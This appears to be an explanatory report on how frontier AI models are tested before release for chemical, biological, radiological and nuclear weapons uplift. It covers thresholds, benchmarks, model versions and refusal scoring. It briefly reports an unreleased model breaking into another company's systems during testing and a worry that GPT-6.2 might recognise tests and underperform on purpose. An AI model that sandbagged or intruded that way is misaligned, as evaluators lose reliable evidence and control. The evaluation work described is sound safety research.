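# Testing Frontier AI Models for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Uplift Before Release

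## What an uplift evaluation measures and what it decides

An uplift evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model makes people more able to cause harm than they would be without it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, run these tests before a release, and outside evaluators and government institutes also run some. Much of the work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. The results help determine whether the company can release the model and what protections it needs.

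The practice is only a few years old. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the first version of its safety policy into effect in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote most of its own that December. By July 2025 every safety framework from a frontier developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) These frameworks describe in advance levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and tie stronger safeguards to them. The main purpose of an uplift evaluation is to find out whether a model has reached one of these thresholds.

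### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful when given the model, compared with the same person using only existing tools such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing it as a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without the model)

A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag in itself. U has to be read alongside the raw success rates, because a rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%, but the two would call for different responses.

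A model can have extensive knowledge and still give little uplift. Suppose 100 people with basic woodworking skills each try to build a playable violin within a year. They have to find the right measurements, get properly seasoned wood, and carve and join the parts without ruining them. With the internet alone, 90% find the measurements, half of those get the wood, and 10% of those succeed at the carving, which makes 4.5 violins. With a model that can supply every published measurement and would get full marks in a written exam on violins, everyone finds the measurements, but the other success rates stay the same. The total rises to 5 violins, so U is about 1.1. A second model is no more help with measurements than the internet, but it can look at a photograph of a half-carved plate and point out where to take off more wood. If that raises success at carving from 10% to 30%, the total is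 13.5 violins and U is 3.

Developing a weapon also requires overcoming several obstacles in sequence, and a model that helps only with obstacles people could already overcome gives them little uplift. An alarming answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than it seems. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from a model, usually stops at such an answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that red-teaming reports rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

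In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to plan a hypothetical bioweapons acquisition, some with only the internet and others also with Claude, its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. These trials measured uplift in planning on paper and did not test whether participants could carry out the plans. A laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight participants found no uplift, but the internet-only group also did surprisingly well. Low uplift is much less reassuring when people could already do the task without the model than when the model is weak.

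The choice of baseline matters more every year. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. If a developer instead updates the baseline to include earlier AI models, the evaluation measures only what each new model adds to its predecessors, and a long series of small increases could pass any threshold without a single model showing much uplift. A fixed baseline captures the total uplift but doesn't show whether holding back a particular model would make any difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates these questions, using "marginal" for the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems, and "absolute" for the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices.

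### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help beyond what they could get anyway) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

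That wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building. In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, still includes both levels, shortened to a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a novel one. Both levels also appear, nearly word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law.

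Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, sets two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. According to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 ability if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree would count as a basic background. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold. *CB Threat Models* says that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, likely meets CB-1.

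CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic described the danger as moderately resourced actors, including teams with expert backing, producing new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help them do so. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, in version 3.3 of the policy. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the new test is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it reads more like a higher threshold, since a model could greatly help a capable team without replacing the best specialists from start to finish.

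The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a single CBRN level, which a model reaches if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what a person could do with the model, but Google DeepMind's definition also requires an estimate of how much harm would follow, which depends on how many people would try.

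None of these definitions includes a success rate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and this criticism seems fair. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a rise from 4.5 to 13.5 successes per hundred would be "meaningful". OpenAI addresses this by setting "indicative thresholds", which are scores on particular tests that it chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. It does not always have one for newer tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it has no such threshold yet for a test of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do on its own.

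Public testing is also uneven across the four CBRN domains. Biology gets most of it, from written questions to laboratory trials, because an outbreak can spread far beyond its first target. Chemical weapons share the biological thresholds, but OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for both. OpenAI is still working out how a radiological attack might happen and has no High or Critical level for radiological weapons. Nuclear testing needs a classified setting and therefore government help, so developers have little to publish beyond how reliably their models refuse.

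### Ability first, then safeguards

OpenAI divides the assessment into two reports. A Capabilities Report collects the test results and goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, for example a laboratory trial or an outside assessment. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways someone could still cause the harm, the protections against this, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them already during development.

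Anthropic also describes its models' capabilities separately from their safeguards, and combines the two only in an overall judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. It was protected by filters that check conversations in real time, a programme that pays people to find ways past them, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic rated the remaining risk from known kinds of weapon as "very low but not negligible". A reader can't tell from that rating alone how much it depended on the filters.

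*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some frameworks list the safeguards required at a threshold, while others call for a new assessment of overall risk once the safeguards are in place.

Evaluators need to measure a model's ability separately from its safeguards, because a single score that mixes them can be close to meaningless. A model that answers 20% of a set of dangerous questions correctly might know only those answers, or it might know 90% of them and decline most of the questions. A model that lacks the knowledge needs few safeguards, but the safety of one that declines depends on its refusals, which may not hold against a patient user and offer little protection if someone steals the model and retrains it. Mixing the two also invites double counting, because refusals can bring the model's measured ability below the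 threshold and then be counted again as safeguards.

Evidence about ability varies a good deal in cost and strength. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches:

- comparing a new model's scores with those of an older model that was safe enough to release
- testing for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck
- simulating a large part of a threat scenario, with and without the model

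Only the simulation measures uplift directly. The cheaper tests are useful mostly for ruling out substantial uplift. If a model cannot do something that every route to a weapon requires, it can provide little uplift. A high score proves much less. OpenAI says some of its own evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot establish that it is above it.

### The bare model and the deployed system

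Evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one people use. The bare model has no tools, added training or means of searching for documents. The deployed system, which users receive, combines the model with tools, settings, retrieval (the ability to search and read while it answers), filters and rules about who gets access. Some of these differences reduce what a user can get out of the model, and others increase it.

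A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests will do badly on a test made up of them, even if it is capable of answering, and filters around the model may block the questions before they reach it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without these safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes tests run with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The tests covered both the launch candidate, the version OpenAI expected to release, and a "railfree" variant that does not decline requests.

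Vaccaro and colleagues list the conditions most likely to raise uplift: practice with the model, software that lets it use tools and search for documents, more computing time for each answer, further training on specialist data, and repeated sessions in which users learn what works. A test that leaves these out tests a weaker system than a determined user would have. OpenAI's rule is to test with the strongest settings, almost no refusals and the best supporting software available, and to treat the result as a lower bound because better methods may appear after release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the same warning about a product that could browse the web and run code.

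Browsing can also push a score too high. As OpenAI points out, a model with internet access may look up the answers to a test meant to measure its reasoning. A malicious user can look things up too, so part of that score is real. But someone stuck on a problem in a laboratory probably won't find an answer key for it online, as the model can for the test.

A test of the bare model with its refusals intact therefore underestimates its capability for two reasons. Removing the refusals and adding the tools corrects both errors. The result then describes what a determined user could achieve if every safeguard failed, which is what a capability threshold concerns. An ordinary customer can get much less from the model, so the result is not a measure of the risk of releasing it.

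### What each error costs

Underestimation, a result that puts a system's dangerous ability lower than a determined user could reach, means that a company may release a model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody can reverse those afterwards. Overestimation means that a company puts safeguards on a model that did not need them. The asymmetry is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the cost of missing that, and F the cost of a false alarm. If safeguards work, applying them is the better choice whenever

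p > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times F, that happens at a probability of 1%. With numbers like these, a developer should act long before it has proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models under precautionary safeguards.

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to reporting "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a small study is likely to find no significant difference whether or not one exists. A claim that uplift is low should come from a test showing that the effect lies within limits chosen in advance.

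Not everyone thinks M is so large. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and chemical misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for such models, but it fails for models that anyone can download. It also assumes that early misuse is visible. Someone planning a biological attack has good reason to keep quiet until it happens, and withdrawing the model does not remove what they have already learned.

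F is easier to overlook because it falls in small amounts on many people who have done nothing wrong. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask some of the same questions, so a filter that blocks one will sometimes block the other. Anthropic vets users by hand before exempting them from its filters, which takes time for both the company and the user. OpenAI measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, especially on sensitive or easily misread topics. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes combining biological safeguards with trust-based access for its life-science model. These arrangements reduce the burden, though researchers without an established institution behind them are likely to find them harder to use. The burden also spreads as more models cross the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as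 High in biology and chemistry, including the cheapest.

A false alarm would do far more harm at the Critical level. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, so an inflated test result could stop work on a model that would have been useful in medicine and other fields.

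## Choosing tasks that stand for the real obstacles

Evaluators can't ask people to build a weapon and see whether a model helps, so they use harmless tasks that need the same abilities. The value of these proxy tasks depends on the threat model behind them, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and where a model would help them. Without a sound threat model, evaluators can easily end up testing whatever is easy to grade. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can say with confidence whether AI increases biological risk without one.

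### From the feared user to a harmless task

Developers already define their thresholds around the users they fear, who are novices pursuing known weapons and experts pursuing new ones. Tests for novices check whether a model can take the place of an experienced colleague, while tests for experts must check for help that even such a colleague couldn't have given. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests for its High and Critical levels separately, along with a group of "informational" assessments. In a comparison of developers' tests from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes a similar split at Anthropic, where the harder tests concerned advanced or state-scale research.

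The next step is to work out what stands in this person's way. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, discusses several obstacles besides a lack of information. Much laboratory know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and rarely write it down. Part of it is physical skill, which comes only with practice. A well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A design on paper still needs repeated physical testing.

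A model can lower some of these obstacles much more than others. It can find and explain published information, and it can often diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, which covers some of the tacit knowledge. It can't practise for the user, and it can advise on obtaining equipment but can't supply it. The obstacles also depend on the user. Ho and Berg point out that many people may already have access to suitable facilities. For someone who works in a laboratory, most of the remaining obstacles may be ones that a model can lower.

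The proxy task should then require the same ability without the hazard. A good example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems. As SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains, the test covers methods that researchers use every day and omits a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. SecureBio expects that a model able to give good advice on harmless methods can give equally good advice on dangerous ones. This is plausible, but the VCT can't confirm it because it leaves out the dangerous methods.

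### Knowledge questions and troubleshooting questions

Ho and Berg reviewed the published biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These sets are appealing because outsiders can look at sample questions and compare scores between companies and over time, which is rarely possible with other kinds of evaluation. The public sets that appeared most often were the VCT and two older ones, WMDP and LAB-Bench.

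The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Ho and Berg find that many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's makers wanted it mainly for research on removing such knowledge from models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. A high score is weak evidence of uplift, because a person with only the internet can also find much of what textbook-style questions cover.

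LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to laboratory work. Its ProtocolQA section has models find mistakes that FutureHouse planted in published protocols. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%. Ho and Berg doubt that planted mistakes resemble the ones people make. They also note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so being able to repair a broken one would add little.

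OpenAI has tried to fix some of these problems. It uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which removes the hints that answer options give, and a newer set called TroubleshootingBench, which draws on mistakes from people's own laboratory experience. OpenAI was still using both when it released its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026.

Questions of this kind are still tidier than real lab problems, because someone has already noticed that the experiment failed, picked out the relevant facts and often supplied a clear picture. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that benchmarks built around charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Its alternative, BioBasicsBench, has models interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks.

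### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and just under six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions based on problems they had faced in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. Each question describes an experimental situation, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

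In the usual format, the model sees a list of statements and must select all the correct ones. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options. But according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind used a single-choice version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI used only the questions without images for Grok 4. Scores from these versions can't be compared with scores from the full test.

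For the human comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions in the areas where they had said they were strongest. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio ranks a model by comparing its score with each expert's on the questions that expert received, then counting how many experts it outscored. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median expert. SecureBio reported the first three results below in 2025. The last is from its April 2026 test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

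| Model | Score on the full VCT | Experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | all |

The experts' average of 22.1% is surprisingly low for people who run successful experiments. It is low because the correct answer to each question is whatever a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, and that models are good at it because they have learned from the writings of many experts. A virologist with a real problem would also ask colleagues, look at the samples again or repeat the experiment. Outscoring 94% of virologists on these questions therefore does not make o3 a better virologist.

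The low human baseline makes models look more impressive than they are, but other features of the test understate their ability. A model that selects three of the four correct statements gets no credit, even though its advice might well have solved the problem. SecureBio has also found a few cases where models consistently disagree with the answer key, and it is no longer clear that the key is right. Formatting can also lower a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer that uses SecureBio's tests, describes models that copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which caused the marking software to treat clear answers as missing.

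### When a test stops ruling anything out

Question sets serve mainly to rule out danger when models fail them, so evaluators learn little from them once nearly every new model passes.

Some made-up numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is over a threshold, and that a model over the threshold would pass a test 99% of the time. At first, only 20% of models below the threshold pass. If this model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 0.1%, which for most purposes rules it out. A few years later, 95% of models below the threshold pass too. The developer will then almost always see a pass, which raises the chance only from 10% to 10.4%.

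GPT-5.5 got nearly half the VCT questions wrong and still outscored every virologist who took the test, so developers of later models of similar strength can't cite worse-than-expert scores as evidence of safety. The test can still show differences between models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of about 61%. The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, such as clues in the wording of the options. If the two versions are otherwise equally difficult, shortcuts can't have accounted for much of the original score.

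Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, look at saturation task by task. They use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common form of it, a model with ability θ gets a question right with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. The information that the question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P). This is largest when P is one half and falls towards zero as P approaches 1. A question that a model answers correctly 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth of the information of an equally sharp one that it answers correctly half the time.

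Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, while some harder ones still separate the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. An average over the whole benchmark can hide these gains. If every recent model gets the same 90% of questions right, a model that doubles its success on the rest from 30% to 60% raises its total score only from 93% to 96%.

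Writing harder questions is the natural response, but it can set the bar for concern too high. AI Frontiers argues that companies have begun to set their thresholds so high that real virologists, whose skills are enough to cause serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". This objection seems right for the lower thresholds. Failing a harder test rules out a risk only if the feared user would need the knowledge it tests. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, for example, has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. A model could fail all of them and still greatly help a novice working with a known weapon, who doesn't need that knowledge.

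### Long written tasks and agent tasks

Short questions test one obstacle at a time. Long written tasks cover more of the process, so they can show whether a model's advice is coherent from one step to the next. OpenAI's set for GPT-5 had questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Markers score the answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer contains. In World-Class Biology the rubric also lists things that an answer must not contain, so a fluent answer with a fatal mistake loses marks. One such mistake may make a plan worthless to someone who can't spot it.

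A rubric measures only what can be judged on paper, though, and outsiders can rarely see it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Ho and Berg checked several companies' reports against STREAM, a list of details that such reports should give. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for its long-form biological questions, compared with 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg accept that some details are left out to protect hazardous information, but they also found omissions that this doesn't explain, such as the range of possible scores.

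In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and has to carry a piece of work through by itself. SecureBio's tests of this kind include:

- writing code to operate a laboratory robot
- ABLE, nine tasks from a protein-design project that require specialised biological AI tools
- ReproBAIT, which involves rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it

On ReproBAIT, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average. Rebuilding a tool is closer to real work than answering a question with five options, since the model has to plan, notice its own errors and finish. It is also harder to fake, because success depends on how well the rebuilt tool performs.

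These tasks run entirely on a computer, so they leave out the difficulties of physical work. Their scores can understate or overstate how much a model would really help. GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning on one set but sometimes lost marks because its code was badly indented, which a human partner would fix in seconds. It also refused many of the ABLE tasks, so little could be concluded about its ability. By contrast, SecureBio tested whether a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals could get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The model got past a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts, but it used a known approach that would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice, so the high score overstates the obstacle it removed.

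### Whom the questions overstate and whom they miss

Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations of mid-2025 were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests largely left out physical skill and access to facilities, the two obstacles that sceptics stress most. They still think Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger either. They also doubt that physical skill matters as much as some sceptics believe, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

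In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review that draws on hundreds of papers, Turner (2026) also asks what the evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefense. His scope is wider than Epoch AI's and includes trials with people, screening of DNA orders and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. That breadth is sensible because a benchmark score covers only a model's answers, and an estimate of risk also has to cover the people who might use them and the defences they would meet.

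The main objection to expert-written questions is that a novice may not be able to ask them. A virologist thought of each VCT question, worded it and attached the right image. The novice violin maker in the earlier example may not notice that a plate is too thick, let alone photograph the right part of it. Suppose a model solves 61% of problems when an expert describes them. If a novice describes the problem well enough 30% of the time and can carry out the advice half the time, the novice gets past only 9% of the problems (0.61 × 0.3 × 0.5). An experienced worker who manages each step 90% of the time gets past 49%, but would also have solved more of them without the model.

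SecureBio partly accepts the objection. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the same models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT concentrates on the problems where experts think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This may be right, but only trials with people can settle it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses two trials that appeared in February 2026. The one in a laboratory found no clear overall benefit for novices, despite the models' high benchmark scores.

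Questions with agreed answers leave out much of what a model could do for experts, because they cover what experts already know. An expert with a hard project may want to know which idea is worth pursuing, which of ten experiments to run first, or how to use an unfamiliar design tool. SecureBio's specialists looked for this kind of help in open-ended conversations. Three of them spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. They thought its tendency to keep to general concepts probably limited its value to novices, but that it could still help experienced people find the critical points in a project. In one case it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), although it still needed human judgement.

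These are the impressions of a few specialists, with no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift in the strict sense. They are still a good reason not to assume that the VCT overstates the help everyone would get just because it probably does so for novices. The test covers only a small part of what an expert might want.

### The newer tests for GPT-6.2

Several tests in the GPT-6.2 system card move towards the expert's problems. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of them.

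Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Someone who could do this well would waste less time on ideas that fail. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had obtained them in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. The model receives the context and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. With only 21 results, the scores are imprecise. If each result counted once as right or wrong, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

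In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as protein stability or gene regulation. OpenAI scores the accuracy of the method's predictions and grades its novelty separately. Both are necessary, since neither guarantees the other. OpenAI runs the test because open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated. The test is therefore only loosely linked to any particular obstacle, and is perhaps better treated as an early warning than as a proxy for one.

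Sequitur Research tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do on its own in simulation. The model had to carry out a genetic modification project on three harmless organisms, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiments, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance once a run had begun. The test closely matches the part of OpenAI's Critical level about completing a biological threat without human intervention. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which removes one of the largest obstacles, and simulated instruments may tolerate more error than real ones.

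OpenAI has no indicative threshold for this test yet. That is understandable for a first attempt, since nobody has much experience of what a given score would mean. But without a threshold, the test has no fixed role in the decision, and a developer that sets one after seeing several models' results will be tempted to put it just above them. Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are also exploratory.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to work with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They judged the model weak at supplying such ideas and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. A model can outscore most virologists on troubleshooting and still be poor at invention, which is a good reason to test the two separately. However, two experts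 using minimal prompts can't show how far a determined specialist would get.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that results were slightly lower than before on the tests for High and slightly higher, on net, on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical but isn't confident, and worries that it may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

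### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Nearly all the tests above are biological, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers suggests how little testing the other domains receive. Anthropic neither ran nor commissioned chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind covered all four domains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used scored question sets only for biology and chemistry and relied on experts' qualitative assessments for the radiological and nuclear domains. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for Llama 4 without describing how they worked. The institute found no mention of tests in any of these domains for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

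WMDP's set of 408 multiple-choice questions is the only chemistry test that recurs in the list, used by both Google DeepMind and xAI. It tests textbook-style knowledge, so it has the same faults as its biological counterpart, and Ho and Berg already considered WMDP largely saturated in 2025. These lists include no chemistry equivalent of the VCT's practical problems or SecureBio's agent tasks.

OpenAI's more recent documents follow the same pattern. The GPT-6.2 system card has a joint heading for biological and chemical capabilities, but the tests under it are grouped under High and Critical "biological" capabilities. In the document on GPT-Rosalind-6, all eight tests under the joint heading are biological, and medicinal chemistry appears only among the model's beneficial abilities. OpenAI's use of biological results as an indicator for chemistry may be reasonable, since models tend to improve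 at many sciences together. But skill at virology troubleshooting has little direct connection with chemical work, which may involve different obstacles. If a model improved only at chemistry, these tests would probably not detect it.

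## Choosing which version of the model to test

Once evaluators have their tasks, they have to decide which version of the model to test. The choice can change the result completely. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio gave the same agent task to two versions from the same point in the model's training. One achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, and the other refused to do it.

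### Four versions and what each can show

The versions differ mainly in their two layers of safeguards, the refusals trained into the model and the separate filters around it. A developer can switch the filters off for a test, but removing the refusals requires producing a different version of the model.

| Version | Trained refusals | Filters | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free variant | off | off | What could a user achieve if every safeguard failed? |
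| Filters-off version | on | off | How much protection does the model itself provide? |
| Launch candidate | on | on or off | Do the results apply to the model about to be released? |
| Deployed system | on | on | What can a user get today? |

The refusal-free variant provides the most direct evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. However, removing the refusals might also change the model's ability, in which case the variant would no longer represent the model on sale. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the versions on tasks that all of them attempt. OpenAI reports that the refusal-free variant of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% on rebuilding published biological AI tools, while the launch candidate scored 82%. After excluding refused questions, SecureBio found that four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62% on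 the VCT. These gaps are small, so the problem seems minor for these models.

Testing with the filters off and the refusals on shows how much protection remains when only the filters fail. This situation is realistic because someone may get past the filters, and SecureBio points out that developers can also turn them off for trusted users. However, this test is a poor measure of the model's ability because the model may refuse tasks it could do.

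The term "launch candidate" refers to a stage of training. Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep adjusting the model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who receives an early checkpoint may be testing a model that nobody will use. Testing the launch candidate reduces that risk, but the term doesn't specify which safeguards were on during the test. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate with the filters off.

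Only the deployed system shows what a user really gets, but by the time it exists, the company has already decided to release it.

An evaluator can't tell how safe the deployed system is by testing its layers separately. If trained refusals miss 10% of dangerous requests and filters miss 5%, the share that gets past both depends on how much the misses overlap. It is 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) if the misses are independent, but 5% if every request that gets past the filters also gets past the refusals. Such overlap is quite possible, since a developer may build both layers from the same examples. Testing only the combination isn't enough either, because if the filters block everything, the evaluator can't tell whether the refusals work.

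SecureBio's published practice is to test a snapshot close to deployment and also ask for versions without filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to assess something properly, it says so in its public report.

### What refusals do to a score

Evaluators have to decide how to count refusals, which are neither right nor wrong answers. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right, while Model B refuses 60 and gets 28 of the other 40 right.

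| How refusals count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As zero | 50% | 28% |
| Left out | 50% | 70% |
| As correct | 50% | 88% |

Model B is either much weaker than Model A or much stronger, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with what it knows. Let r be the share of questions a model refuses, a its accuracy on the ones it answers, and h the accuracy it would have had on the ones it refused. Its true ability is then

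(1 − r)a + rh

Counting refusals as zero assumes that h is 0, counting them as correct assumes that h is 1, and leaving them out, which evaluators call refusal-corrected scoring, assumes that h equals a. The last assumption is usually the most sensible, but it fails if the refused questions are harder or easier than the rest. Models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may well be among the hardest. If Model B would have got only 20 of its 60 refused questions right, its true score would be 48%, slightly below Model A's.

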